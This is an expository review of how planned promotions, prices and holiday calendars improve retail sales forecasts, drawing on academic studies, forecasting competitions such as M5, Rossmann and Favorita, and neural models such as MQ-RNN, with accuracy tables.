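A supermarket category can contain hundreds of products, each with its own price, advertisements and displays. In *Demand forecasting with high dimensional data*, Ma, Fildes and Huang (2014) looked for promotions that might affect peanut butter sales. They had 3,222 candidate inputs and fitted their models to 200 weeks of sales. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more inputs than weeks.

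One remedy is the lasso, which chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ to minimise

$$\sum_t e_t^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The second sum penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The forecaster chooses the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by checking which value works best on data held back from the fitting. One weakness of the lasso is that, when inputs move together, it tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Shops often promote several products of a brand in the same week, so the lasso may drop the coffee's own price and keep the price of the decaffeinated version.

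Principal components analysis replaces a group of inputs that move together with a few weighted combinations that retain most of their variation. This avoids arbitrarily dropping some of several similar inputs, but the method forms the combinations without using sales data, so it can discard variation that would have predicted sales. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them all towards zero but rarely removes any.

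Ma and colleagues guard against the lasso's arbitrary choices by working in three stages. They first fit a product's sales to its own prices and promotions, then fit the remaining errors to the rest of the category, and finally what is left to other categories. For one-week-ahead forecasts with every candidate input available, the staged procedure had a mean absolute error of 6.09 units, compared with 6.17 for a single lasso applied to all the inputs at once. Huang and colleagues deal with the same problem by running a second lasso on the product's own inputs and adding back whatever it selects.

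### Forecasts with and without the plan

Fildes and colleagues conclude in their review that some of the more ambitious regressions beat every simpler method, including those retailers use, but that there is very little evidence that many other complex methods help. Most experiments compare different ways of using planned promotions, prices and calendar events, and only a few include a forecast based on sales history alone.

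Ma and colleagues compared a model that included promotions with a benchmark based only on past sales. Their data cover 926 food and drink products over 320 weeks in a medium-sized Chicago grocery store. The benchmark was exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern. The other model, an autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) model, added each product's own prices, displays and advertisements, along with nine holidays. They assumed that the store knew its promotions in advance. The ADL model reduced the mean absolute error from 8.14 units to 6.32 one week ahead, or by 22%, and from 8.14 to 6.48 four weeks ahead, or by 20%.

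Part of that gain may come from replacing exponential smoothing with regression. Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Seasonal Sales with Many Drivers*, make a closer comparison by running the same families of model with and without the extra inputs. They used 173 weeks of data on 988 products from one of the largest stores of a Portuguese supermarket chain, and forecast sales 1 to 13 weeks ahead from 22 starting dates. The 43 inputs described prices, the number of days on promotion, the last week of each month (when people get paid) and public holidays. The models included ridge regression, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which predicts sales from past sales and past forecast errors.

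Models with the inputs were around 10% more accurate than the history-only models and did better at every horizon. The gain may have been smaller than in Chicago partly because promotions were rarer. Depending on the category, the Portuguese store promoted its products in 3% to 11% of weeks, whereas the Chicago store cut prices by more than 5% in 19% to 47% of weeks. In theory, knowing the promotion plan should remove more of the error as promotions become more frequent, until they run in half of all weeks. The studies also used different error measures and horizons, so this is only a rough comparison.

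Neither study includes a forecast from a model that uses data on past promotions but not planned ones, so the 10% and 22% combine the value of both kinds of data. These figures also include the effect of the holiday calendar, and both studies assume that the stores followed their plans exactly.

### Promoted weeks and normal weeks

An average over all weeks does not show which weeks' forecasts improved. *SKU demand forecasting in the presence of promotions* (Gür Ali, Sayın and colleagues, 2009) tested methods of increasing complexity on product sales from a European grocery retailer. In weeks without promotions, simple methods based on past sales did very well. In promoted weeks, regression trees, which split past weeks into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, were substantially more accurate. The trees used summaries of past sales and promotions for the product and for related products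 and stores. More detailed inputs helped only the more advanced methods. The benchmarks included base-lift, so in promoted weeks the trees were compared with a method that also used the promotion plan.

Huang and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale. They forecast 1,831 products in 28 categories, each category from a different American store, up to eight weeks ahead from 18 starting dates. Their error measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average error by the average week-to-week change in the product's past sales. All three methods below had the promotion plan:

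| | Base-lift | Regression on the product's own plan | Regression with rivals' plans too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 0.775 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| Promoted weeks | 1.915 | 1.319 | 1.294 |
| Normal weeks | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.604 |

Regression on the product's own plan reduced the error by 31% in promoted weeks and by 1% in normal weeks. The average error over all weeks fell from 22.9 to 15.7 units. The averages for the two kinds of week imply that about 13% of the forecasts were for promoted weeks, and that those weeks accounted for 96% of the reduction.

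Base-lift's large error in promoted weeks suggests that knowing a promotion is coming is of limited help if the forecast assumes it will have the same effect as the last one. Some of the 31% gain may come from the regression's other inputs, such as holidays and seasonal terms, but those would also have helped in normal weeks, where the gain was tiny.

The study's main aim was to test what happens when the effects of promotions change over time, for instance because a discount chain opens nearby. A statistical test found signs of change in more than 99% of cases. Huang and colleagues tried two corrections to the regression that included rivals' plans. The first averaged forecasts from ten versions of the model, fitted to histories of different lengths, and lowered the overall MASE by only 0.2%. The second added the average error of the past 16 weeks to each new forecast. This lowered the MASE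 from 0.604 to 0.598 in normal weeks but raised it from 1.294 to 1.316 in promoted ones, possibly because a few large promotional errors distorted the average.

Huang and colleagues then used averaging for promoted weeks and the error correction for normal weeks. This combination lowered the MASE by 1.1% on 1,605 products from 28 other stores. On this evidence, adjusting for changing effects matters much less than using more than one promotion to estimate the uplift.

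The best way to handle many inputs also depends on the kind of week. In the Portuguese study, ridge regression was the most accurate method in normal weeks, but ARIMA with principal components did better in promoted weeks. Ramos and colleagues suggest that ridge regression shrinks the promotional effects too much. A penalty strong enough to suppress dozens of unimportant inputs also weakens the coefficient of the most important input in a promoted week. Ridge regression still ranked first over all weeks because promotions were rare in this store.

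### Promotions on other products

A retailer knows the plans for all the products on its shelves, so when it forecasts a product's sales, it can use rival products' planned discounts as well as the product's own. A manufacturer usually knows only its own plans. Adding the information about rival products improves accuracy only slightly on average, but the gain varies greatly between categories.

In an early test in 2014, Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien added the prices and promotions of competing products to an autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) model. They used sales of 122 products in six categories from a large American chain. According to Ma and colleagues, the added information improved accuracy across a range of categories. The benchmark model already included each product's own prices and promotions. The study added up sales across 83 stores, which removes much of the noise, and an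 analyst had to select the inputs for each product by hand.

Ma and colleagues automated the selection and worked with a single store. These are their mean absolute errors, in units, when the lasso could choose from all the inputs in each group:

| Inputs | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Past sales only | 8.14 | 8.14 |
| Plus the product's own plan | 6.32 | 6.48 |
| Plus plans for the same category | 6.12 | 6.16 |
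| Plus plans for other categories | 6.09 | 6.15 |

Adding promotions of other products in the same category reduced the error by a further 3% one week ahead and 5% four weeks ahead. Adding those in other categories made almost no difference. The paper's abstract reports a 14.3% improvement over the model with only the product's own plan, but 14.3% is the share of the total gain over exponential smoothing that came from all other inputs. The product's own inputs produced the remaining 85.7%. The review by Fildes and colleagues also reports a 12.6% improvement from other products' promotions for the version published in 2016, which is well above the fall in error shown here.

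Averaged over forecasts of one to four weeks, using plans for the same category lowered the error by 18% for milk and 7% for yogurt, but by only about 1% for soup, cold cereal and frozen pizza. More frequent promotions don't explain the larger improvements, since milk had the least frequent price cuts of the 15 categories and frozen pizza had the most frequent. Perhaps shoppers switch more readily between cartons of milk than between pizzas, though the study didn't test this.

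Adding other categories slightly increased the error for mayonnaise and peanut butter. For five categories, including soup and yogurt, the selection procedure found no other category whose promotions helped predict sales.

The full set of plans from all selected categories improved the forecasts only when the researchers kept re-estimating the model. When they fitted each model once and used it for the remaining 80 weeks, those plans made the forecasts no better than the product's own plan alone, though reducing them to a few principal components still gave a gain of about 2%. The effects of individual products on each other's sales seem to be weak and to change over time, so a model that estimates them in detail soon goes out of date.

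The 2019 study by Huang and colleagues also found little benefit from including rivals' plans. Including them lowered the average error in units by 2%, but the change in the MASE was too small to distinguish from chance. An average in units gives more weight to fast-selling products, so the benefit may be mostly on those. Fildes and colleagues doubt whether cannibalisation affects a single product in a single store strongly enough for modelling it to improve stock on the shelf. They also note that identifying which products take sales from which others requires a lot of work, and suggest that retailers would do it only for their important categories.

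### The weeks after a promotion

Most of these experiments divide weeks into promoted and normal, which counts the dip in sales after a promotion as part of normal weeks. *On the identification of sales forecasting models in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2015) studies regressions that include past promotions. Its benchmarks include exponential smoothing, which used only past sales, and base-lift, which used the promotion plan. *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail* (Hewage, Perera and Bandara, 2025) cites the study as evidence that a regression that includes past promotions can detect the dip without anyone marking the affected weeks.

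Hewage and colleagues measured accuracy separately for normal, promotional and post-promotional weeks. They used 55 products in 75 stores of an American retailer, which gave 3,364 series, and tested the methods on the last 26 of 156 weeks. Their percentage error divides each miss by the average of the forecast and actual sales:

| Method | Normal | Promotional | Post-promotional |
|---|---|---|---|
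| Exponential smoothing, past sales only | 37% | 58% | 61% |
| Exponential smoothing with the type of week | 38% | 45% | 74% |
| Base-lift | 27% | 33% | 27% |
| LightGBM with prices and promotions | 29% | 27% | 38% |
| LightGBM with the type of week as well | 28% | 25% | 29% |

Like the regressions and regression trees, LightGBM, the decision-tree program, was more accurate than base-lift in promoted weeks but not in normal ones. The exponential smoothing in the top row was the only method that did not use the promotion plan. It was much less accurate than base-lift even in normal weeks, when base-lift adds no uplift. In those weeks, base-lift still benefits from a baseline that leaves out earlier promotional peaks and from being able to assume that no promotion is due.

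Gür Ali and colleagues found that simple methods do well in normal weeks, while Hewage and colleagues found that they do badly. This apparent disagreement may arise because the simple methods in Hewage and colleagues' study used sales records that still contained the promotional peaks. Base-lift, which did well, uses the same exponential smoothing model for its baseline but applies it to records without the peaks.

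Promotional peaks reduce forecast accuracy most just after the promotion, because exponential smoothing treats part of the jump in sales as a lasting rise. In the post-promotional weeks, its forecasts were on average 37% above the baseline, while actual sales were 24% below it.

The very low errors of base-lift and the second LightGBM model in weeks labelled post-promotional are probably unrealistic. Hewage and colleagues decided whether a week after a promotion was post-promotional by comparing its actual sales with the baseline. Those sales aren't known when the forecast is made, so the label gives a model information about the outcome. Selecting weeks by their actual sales also makes the average dip look deeper than a forecaster should expect after a typical promotion.

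The LightGBM model without the label is a fairer guide. It forecast almost no dip, with sales 0.7% below the baseline on average, and its error was 38% instead of 29%. Its inputs included sales in the previous three weeks but no past promotions. Adding a term for "promotion last week" might remove some of the extra error. Like the lagged price in the coffee regression, this term uses only information the retailer has in advance.

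### A case where adding the price made forecasts worse

Abolghasemi, Gerlach and colleagues (2019), in *Demand forecasting in supply chain*, obtained a result that seems to contradict the rest of the evidence. They forecast demand for an Australian food manufacturer, using 843 series, each for one product at one location, with sales added up across retailers. The models learned from 104 weeks and forecast the next eight. The only extra input was the price, which the researchers treated as known for those eight weeks. The table gives the MASE for series of low, moderate and high volatility:

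| Method | Low | Moderate | High | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Exponential smoothing with price | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ARIMA | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| ARIMA with price | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Like Ramos and colleagues, the researchers compared models that had the planned information with benchmarks that did not. Adding the price increased the error of exponential smoothing by 21% but halved the error of ARIMA. The price series did contain useful information. Its average correlation with demand was −0.83, and a regression on price alone, with coefficients that could drift over time, had a MASE of 0.25. The increase in error must therefore come from how the exponential smoothing model used the price.

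The model forecasts sales as a current level plus a price effect. After each week, it adjusts the level by a fraction of the forecast error. Suppose the level is 90 jars and a promotion adds another 90, but the model has estimated an uplift of only 60. It forecasts 150 jars and actual sales are 180, so the error is 30. With a smoothing weight of one half, the level rises by 15 jars, and if the promotion has ended, the next week's forecast is 15 jars too high. If the model had left out the price effect, the error would have been 90 and the level would have risen by 45.

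For a given level and smoothing weight, any estimated uplift between zero and twice the true one gives a better forecast for the promoted week than leaving the price out. The result therefore implies that the price coefficient was far off for many products, or that including the price disturbed the rest of the model. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but poor estimation is plausible, because the software has to estimate the starting level, any trend, the smoothing weights and the price effect together from about two years of data.

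Other experiments show that exponential smoothing can benefit from promotional inputs. In the Portuguese study, exponential smoothing with principal components was less accurate than the other models that had the inputs, but substantially more accurate than every history-only model. In the study by Hewage and colleagues, adding the type of week cut the error from 58% to 45% in promoted weeks but raised it from 61% to 74% afterwards. They used one program for the plain model and another for the extended one, so the inputs may not account for the whole change. All three research teams used the same R package for exponential smoothing with extra inputs, so the software alone doesn't explain why the Australian results were worse.

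The most reliable model in the Australian test was a refined version of base-lift. It forecast the baseline with ARIMA and the uplift with a regression fitted separately for each range of promotional prices. Its MASE stayed between 0.16 and 0.17 in all three volatility groups, while the error of ARIMA with price rose to 0.39 for the most volatile series. Separating the baseline from the uplift can evidently work well, provided the forecaster estimates the uplift from all past promotions at similar prices, not just the last one.

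## What forecasting competitions show

In a forecasting competition, the organisers hold back the latest sales and ask everyone to forecast them from the same data. Researchers who test their own regression choose which benchmarks it has to beat, whereas competitors face rivals who are trying to win. But competitors have little reason to measure what each input contributed, so the results often show that a model with prices and events did well, but not how well it would have done using past sales alone.

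### What Walmart supplied for M5

The M5 competition ran from March to June 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams took part. Walmart provided daily sales of 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, or 30,490 series in all. The records began in January 2011, and the teams had to forecast sales for the 28 days from 23 May to 19 June 2016.

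Besides past sales, the teams received the price of each product in each store and week, and a calendar of events such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter. They also knew which days each state's stores accepted purchases under SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme once known as food stamps. Many states spread SNAP payments over ten days of the month. The organisers describe SNAP days as promotions, but the data included no advertisements, displays or promotion plan. The three special events in the 28 test days were Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA basketball finals.

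### Prices and events as columns of a table

Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods, and most of those used LightGBM. This program builds gradient-boosted trees, which work from a table with one row for each product, store and period. For the jar of coffee, with sales recorded up to week 10 and a price cut planned for week 13, part of the table might look like this:

| Week | Jars sold four weeks earlier | Price ÷ regular price | Days until Easter | Jars sold |
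|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 1.00 | 42 | 90 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.80 | 35 | 180 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 28 | 90 |
| 13 | 180 | 0.80 | 7 | to forecast |

The row for week 13 has an entry in every column except the last. The planned price goes in the same column as past prices, so the program needs no special mechanism for covariates whose future values are known. Covariates known only for the past, such as footfall, must be lagged, as past sales are here.

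The program starts by forecasting the average, 100 jars, for every row. It then builds a small tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the errors. The question "is the price below 0.9 of the regular price?" separates promoted weeks, where the forecast is 80 jars too low, from the rest, where it is 10 too high. The program adds only a fraction of this correction, such as a tenth, which moves the forecasts to 108 for promoted weeks and 99 for the rest. The next tree predicts the remaining errors. If every tree used the same question, the forecasts after 22 trees would be 172 and 91.

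Later trees split on other variables, and one split can be nested inside another. If price cuts raise coffee sales more in the week before Easter, a tree can split on the price and then on the days until Easter, whereas a regression would need someone to add a term for the combination. When the table covers many products, forecasts for those with few promotions can also draw on data from the others.

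Trees forecast a constant for each group, which is a weakness when a plan goes beyond past experience. If the deepest past discount was 30%, a planned 50% discount gets the same forecast as a 30% one. For the same reason, trees can't continue a rising trend without help.

*Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) lists a typical set of columns for M5. Apart from labels identifying each series, 13 columns describe past sales, from yesterday's to those of 364 days ago, and 12 hold the date, the price and its latest change, the number of weeks on sale, SNAP days in each state and the type of event. Raw prices are hard to use across products, because four dollars may be cheap for coffee and expensive for soup, so Iyer and Dabbeeru divide each price by the product's highest recent price.

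### Encoding holidays

A column for the week of the year is enough to predict when sales will peak for Christmas, but not for Easter. Easter Sunday fell in week 14 in 2015 and week 12 in 2016, so a model trained on 2015 sales by week number would have forecast the 2016 peak two weeks late. A column that marks Easter Sunday gives the model the correct date, but it doesn't mark the days before, when people shop for Easter.

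One solution is to give the model counts of the days before and after each event. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020), a review of six contests held before M5, describes how the winner of the Rossmann sales contest used counters for the days until an event, the days since it began and the days since it ended. A decision tree can then split on whether Easter is less than four days away. The winner also used these counters for promotions, where the number of days since a promotion ended lets a model learn the post-promotion dip.

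In a linear regression, a single column counting the days to or from an event makes predicted sales change by the same amount each day, so separate columns for individual days work better. The winner of a 2015 contest on Walmart's sales around storms used separate columns for Black Friday, the day after Thanksgiving, and for the days on either side.

A forecaster can also account for holidays by shifting the past sales data instead of adding variables to the model. In a 2014 contest on weekly sales in Walmart's departments, all of the top eight entries shifted earlier years so that the holidays lined up. An ordinary seasonal model could then treat a moving holiday as part of the yearly pattern. After this shift, the third-placed entry averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted for growth and warm days. Its error was only 4% higher than the winner's.

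Some holidays have too few past examples for a model to estimate their effect on sales. A 2018 contest to forecast visits to Japanese restaurants had Golden Week, a run of public holidays, in its test period but only one earlier Golden Week in its training data. Some contestants relabelled the holidays as Saturdays, the day before as a Friday and the day after as a Monday. Several leading contestants tested this after the contest and found that it improved their forecasts considerably.

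M5's training data contain six Easters. The 30,490 series make it easier to learn which products sell more at Easter, but they all share those six Easters, so anything unusual about one of those years affects thousands of series at once.

### The same model with and without calendar inputs

The cleanest evidence on covariates in M5 comes from the organisers' benchmarks, not from the contestants. The organisers used exponential smoothing to forecast Walmart's total daily sales, and then divided the total among products and stores according to their shares of sales in the last 28 days of the training data. They repeated this with two extra inputs: the number of states, from zero to three, with a SNAP day on that date, and a flag for whether the date had a special event. They ran the same pair of tests with ARIMA. These are the WRMSSE scores at six of the twelve levels of aggregation, and on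 average:

| Level | Smoothing the total | With calendar inputs | ARIMA on the total | With calendar inputs | Smoothing each series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.615 | 0.374 | 0.426 |
| State | 0.550 | 0.494 | 0.673 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Store | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.753 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Department | 0.640 | 0.567 | 0.768 | 0.606 | 0.557 |
| Product, all stores | 1.029 | 1.026 | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.012 |
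| Product in one store | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.796 | 0.691 | 0.671 |

Adding the calendar inputs lowered the average error of exponential smoothing by 5.7% and that of ARIMA by 13%. For total sales, the errors fell by 25.5% and 39%, respectively, but for single products in single stores, both rose by about 0.2%.

With the inputs, both models have about the same error, so ARIMA's larger gain mainly reflects its higher error without them. The gain therefore depends on how much of the calendar's effect a history-only model already captures. The organisers treated the daily data as having a weekly season. SNAP days recur every month, so a history-only model with a monthly pattern might have captured part of their effect without the dates as an input.

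The theory of aggregation predicts a larger gain for total sales, because events affect all the stores together while much of the noise cancels out. The organisers divided the total using fixed shares, which also limits the gain at lower levels. Suppose a store sells 70 units of food and 30 of other goods on a normal day, and a SNAP day raises food sales by 10%. A model that includes this effect correctly forecasts a total of 107 units. Fixed shares then give 74.9 units of food and 32.1 of other goods, but actual sales are 77 and 30. The SNAP input therefore improves the forecast for food but worsens the one for other goods.

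The same thing happens between states, because the model uses only the number of states with a SNAP day. A payment day in Texas alone raises the forecasts for California and Wisconsin too. The near-zero result for single products therefore doesn't show that SNAP days are useless at that level. To test that, the organisers would have had to estimate a separate effect for each product or department.

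Neither model used prices, so the comparison does not show what prices add to accuracy. It also covers only one four-week period. The 25.5% gain for total sales comes from one series of 28 daily figures, and three of the events in that period may not be typical of the year.

The last column of the table shows the results of applying exponential smoothing without covariates to each of the 30,490 series and adding up the forecasts. The average error is slightly lower than for either model with calendar inputs. The models with calendar inputs were still more accurate for total sales, but forecasting each series separately captured differences between stores and departments that the fixed shares missed. The organisers did not test a separate model with calendar inputs for each series.

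### What the winners' lead contains

The winning entry, by South Korean undergraduate YeonJun Im, scored 0.520, 22.4% below the score for exponential smoothing of each series. Im trained 220 LightGBM models on data grouped by store, category or department, and averaged the predictions of six models for each forecast. The inputs included past sales, prices, events and SNAP days.

Makridakis and colleagues list the use of such outside information among the reasons for the leaders' success, and note that all five winners used it. But the winners also trained each model on many series at once, and most averaged several models. These practices could have lowered the error even without the outside information, and no winner's entry includes a version without it for comparison.

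Two other benchmarks suggest that training on many series was not enough by itself. The organisers trained a neural network and a random forest, another method that averages many trees, on all the series together, without dates, prices or events. The models scored 0.961 and 1.065, far worse than exponential smoothing. This is weak evidence for covariates, because both models used only 14 days of sales at a time and the organisers put much less effort into them than a contestant would.

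Im beat exponential smoothing by 53% for total sales but by only 3% for single products in single stores. The benchmarks with calendar inputs show a similar pattern, but this isn't enough to establish that covariates caused it. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, was more accurate than Im for total sales, partly because of a correction that used no covariates.

Anderer's entry, which scored 0.528, is informative because its two parts used different data. The first part was a set of LightGBM models, one for each store, whose inputs were basic calendar and price features but not past sales. These models were trained to predict past sales, but they could not respond to a product's most recent week. The second part was N-BEATS, a neural network that forecast the five highest levels of aggregation from past sales alone. Anderer scaled the LightGBM forecasts to follow the trend in the network's forecasts.

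The final score also includes the N-BEATS correction, so it does not show that prices and the calendar can replace recent sales. The entry was also weak at forecasting individual products. Its error for products across all stores was 1.023, compared with 1.012 for exponential smoothing of each series, and it ranked 48th or 49th among the top 50 at the three lowest levels. Rounding may have contributed, because Anderer submitted only whole numbers, which are coarse forecasts for a product that sells once every few days.

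Masanori Miyahara, who came fourth, found that several price features were important to forecast accuracy. Price features can help even if prices never change, because a decision tree can use the price level to separate cheap, fast-selling products from expensive, slow-selling ones. Their importance therefore does not measure how much knowing about a coming price cut improves accuracy.

### Where the test-period prices came from

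The price file covered both the training and the test weeks. Each entry is a product's average price over seven days in one store, and a blank means the product was not sold that week. Posit Academy's *Walmart Sales*, a teaching version of the data, repeats this description and adds that prices may change during both periods.

This strongly suggests that contestants received the prices Walmart later charged, not those it had planned in May 2016. A retailer could work out an average planned price beforehand, but it could not know which products would go unsold. The organisers don't say outright how they produced the file. If it had any blanks in the test weeks, teams could have learned something from them about the sales they were trying to forecast.

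Using actual future prices instead of planned ones probably gave only a small advantage in M5, because Walmart's prices change little and a firm price plan would have been nearly identical. Later work still assumes that future prices are known. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) treats M5's prices, events and SNAP days as known-future covariates while forecasting weekly sales up to 52 weeks ahead and monthly sales up to 24 months ahead. A real price plan would be far from firm at those horizons.

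Weekly average prices also omit some of the information in a real plan. If a store cuts a price by 20% for two days, the weekly average falls by less than 6%, and a forecaster can't tell from it which two days' forecasts to raise.

### A chain with few promotions

In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) argues that Walmart is unrepresentative of other retailers. Its "everyday low price" strategy relies very little on promotions, which makes sales easier to forecast from their own history. Kolassa suspects this is why only 7.5% of the teams beat exponential smoothing of each series. Even Im's entry was more accurate than that benchmark on only 58.5% of the series, and the benchmark beat all five winners on 19.3%.

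Kolassa shows sales of bottled water in a European shop that ran many kinds of promotion. The promotions that sold the most water did not have the deepest price cuts, a pattern that M5's single price column could not have explained.

Kolassa also doubts that small gains in accuracy matter much for everyday orders. A shop at one European retailer could order only 168 of 929 products in single units, and the most common pack held 12. A shop that has run out of a product orders one pack of 12 whether the forecast is five or nine. Promotional orders are often many times the size of a pack, so a better forecast is more likely to change them. M5 contained few of the cases in which knowing the plan is most useful.

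*Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) compares sales in M5 with sales at Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, and at a Greek supermarket chain. This doesn't resolve Kolassa's objection, because the paper compares only sales patterns, not the prices, promotions and events that might explain them.

The tests in which Iyer and Dabbeeru blanked out the plan address the objection more directly. On M5, blanking out the plan raised LightGBM's error for single products in single stores by 0.006, or only 0.7%. Replacing only the prices with regular prices raised it by just 0.001. For their world model, the increases were 0.023 for the whole plan and 0.001 for prices.

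In another test, the world model received each product's plan in a random order, so it had the right number of events and price cuts but on the wrong dates. Its error rose by 2% on M5, compared with 52% on the breakfast products and 64% on frozen entrees at Dominick's. Both tests support Kolassa's view that M5's prices contain little that a forecaster can use. They don't contradict the 25.5% gain from calendar inputs, because they measure accuracy at the lowest level of aggregation, where the organisers' benchmarks also gained nothing. They also cover November 2015 to February 2016, not the competition's test period.

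### Rossmann and Favorita

Kolassa hopes that future competitions will include promotional data. Two earlier Kaggle contests had already done so in a simple form.

In Rossmann's 2015 contest, contestants forecast the daily sales of 1,115 drugstores up to 48 days ahead. They knew which days would have a promotion or a holiday, but not how many customers there would be. They also had weather records and Google search statistics. The winner used XGBoost, an earlier program for boosted trees, with the event counters described above and columns such as average past sales on promoted and unpromoted days.

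Favorita's contest, which ended in 2018, was closer to M5. Contestants forecast unit sales of up to 3,901 products in 54 stores for the next 16 days, using information on promotions, holidays and oil prices. The data showed whether a product would be on promotion but not how large the discount was, and included no product prices. The winner averaged forecasts from boosted trees and neural networks, and trained some of these models separately for each of the 16 days.

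Bojer and Meldgaard compared the winners with the seasonal naive forecast. The last row gives the same comparison for M5, calculated from the organisers' scores:

| Contest | What contestants forecast | Longest horizon | Winner's error below seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 2014 | Weekly sales by department | 39 weeks | 27% |
| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily sales by store | 48 days | 74% |
| Favorita, 2018 | Daily sales by product and store | 16 days | 60% |
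| M5 (Walmart), 2020 | Daily sales at 12 levels | 28 days | 39% |

The winners' leads were smaller in the two contests with Walmart's data. This fits Kolassa's argument, but the contests used different error measures, horizons and levels of aggregation. In the 2014 contest, the first-, second- and fourth-placed entries did not use the promotional markdowns, temperatures or fuel prices that Walmart supplied.

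The seasonal naive forecast is also a poor baseline for a retailer that runs promotions, because it repeats the sales of an earlier period, promotions included. A simple entry in Rossmann's contest is a more useful baseline. It forecast each day's sales as the median of past days with the same store, weekday, year and promotion status. The winner beat this entry by 31%, which implies that the entry's error was more than 60% below that of seasonal naive. Most of the winner's lead over seasonal naive therefore required no machine learning. It is unclear how much of the simple entry's improvement came from the promotion flag, because a median over many days is also less noisy than a single past week. Comparing the entry with a median by store, weekday and year alone would have separated the two effects.

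The third-place entry was a neural network whose inputs included the calendar, promotions, store details and event counters, but no past sales. Like Anderer's trees in M5, it learned each store's usual level of sales during training. No second model corrected its forecasts, so it is a better test than Anderer's entry of how accurate forecasts from known-future inputs can be without recent sales. Daily takings for a whole store are probably steadier than sales of one product, which would make recent figures less necessary.

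Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that information on promotions and holidays was essential to high accuracy in the Rossmann contest, but they give no scores for the leading models without that information. Across the six contests, they found no significant benefit from weather and economic data, even though some contestants had the actual weather for the forecast period. The winner of the 2015 contest on Walmart's sales around storms reported that weather data helped only a little.

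Their review gives no figure for what the promotion flags added to accuracy in the Favorita contest. The winner and the entry in 50th place had almost the same error, at 40% and 41% of the seasonal naive forecast's error, and the leading entries used similar inputs and methods, so we can learn little about any one input from their ranking. The contest was also a poor test of holiday information, because the winner trained the final models on five months of data or less, which included no example of the same season in an earlier year.

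Iyer and Dabbeeru later tested the flags on Favorita's ten busiest stores over a 28-day horizon. When they switched off the promotion, holiday and payday flags at forecast time, LightGBM's forecasts for the affected days fell by 28% and its error for individual products in individual stores rose by 5.5%. This rise in error is about eight times the proportional increase on M5, although Favorita's data have no prices. As with their other tests of this kind, the increase probably overstates the value of the plan.

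## Neural networks trained on a retailer's own data

The winner of the Favorita contest averaged forecasts from boosted trees and neural networks, which take in the promotion plan differently. A tree receives the plan as entries in one row of a table. A neural network calculates its forecast through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most networks for retail forecasting have an encoder, which condenses the past into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which combines this list with the known-future covariates for each period of the horizon.

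### From the plan to a forecast

Amazon's MQ-RNN is an early example, and the company's researchers have since built several models on it. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* sets out the steps. In the notation used for the jar of coffee, and leaving out static covariates, they are

$$s = \text{encoder}(y_{1:T},\, x_{1:T},\, z_{1:T}),$$

$$(c_1,\dots,c_H,\,c) = \text{global}(s,\, z_{T+1:T+H}), \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = \text{local}(c_h,\, c,\, z_{T+h}).$$

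The encoder is a recurrent network that processes the past one week at a time, updating its summary $s$ each week. For the coffee, the summary might reflect sales of about 90 jars in an ordinary week and twice as many with a price cut. The global part of the decoder uses this summary and the whole future plan to produce a set of numbers $c_h$ for each week ahead and a general set $c$. The local part forecasts each week from $c_h$, $c$ and that week's entry in the plan. In week 3 the entry is a price cut, so the forecast can jump to 180 and return to 90 in week 4.

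The local part uses the same weights for every week ahead, so whatever it learns from a promotion one week away also applies to one ten weeks away. According to the paper, this part enables the model to forecast sharp spikes. The global part can account for effects that spread between weeks, such as a holiday that changes sales in the weeks before it.

During training, the network makes a forecast from every week of a product's history rather than from a few randomly chosen dates. With a 52-week horizon, it can therefore train on the same past promotion up to 52 times, each time from a different number of weeks ahead. But if that promotion sold unusually well by chance, all of those examples share the error.

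The researchers tested MQ-RNN on weekly sales of about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained it on data up to the end of 2015 and made forecasts up to 52 weeks ahead from each week of 2016. They then changed one feature of the model at a time. A recursive version was less accurate and usually produced flat forecasts. A version called MQ-CNN, with an encoder that combines sales from fixed distances in the past, was the most accurate. Every version had promotions among its inputs, so the tests compare ways of using planned promotions but don't measure how much they add to accuracy.

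### Matching a future promotion to past ones

MQ-CNN summarises a product's history in the same way whatever the plan contains. If a product had a promotion one week in nine, most of the summary may describe ordinary weeks. *MQTransformer* (Eisenach, Patel and Madeka, 2020) changed the decoder so that it can go back to the history separately for each future week. It uses attention, which takes an average over past weeks, weighting each by how well it matches the week being forecast.

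Suppose two past price cuts sold 170 and 190 jars of coffee. When the network forecasts week 3, it might give each of them a weight of 0.45 and leave 0.1 for ordinary weeks of 90 jars. The average is then 171 jars. (The real network averages its internal summaries of those weeks, not the sales themselves.)

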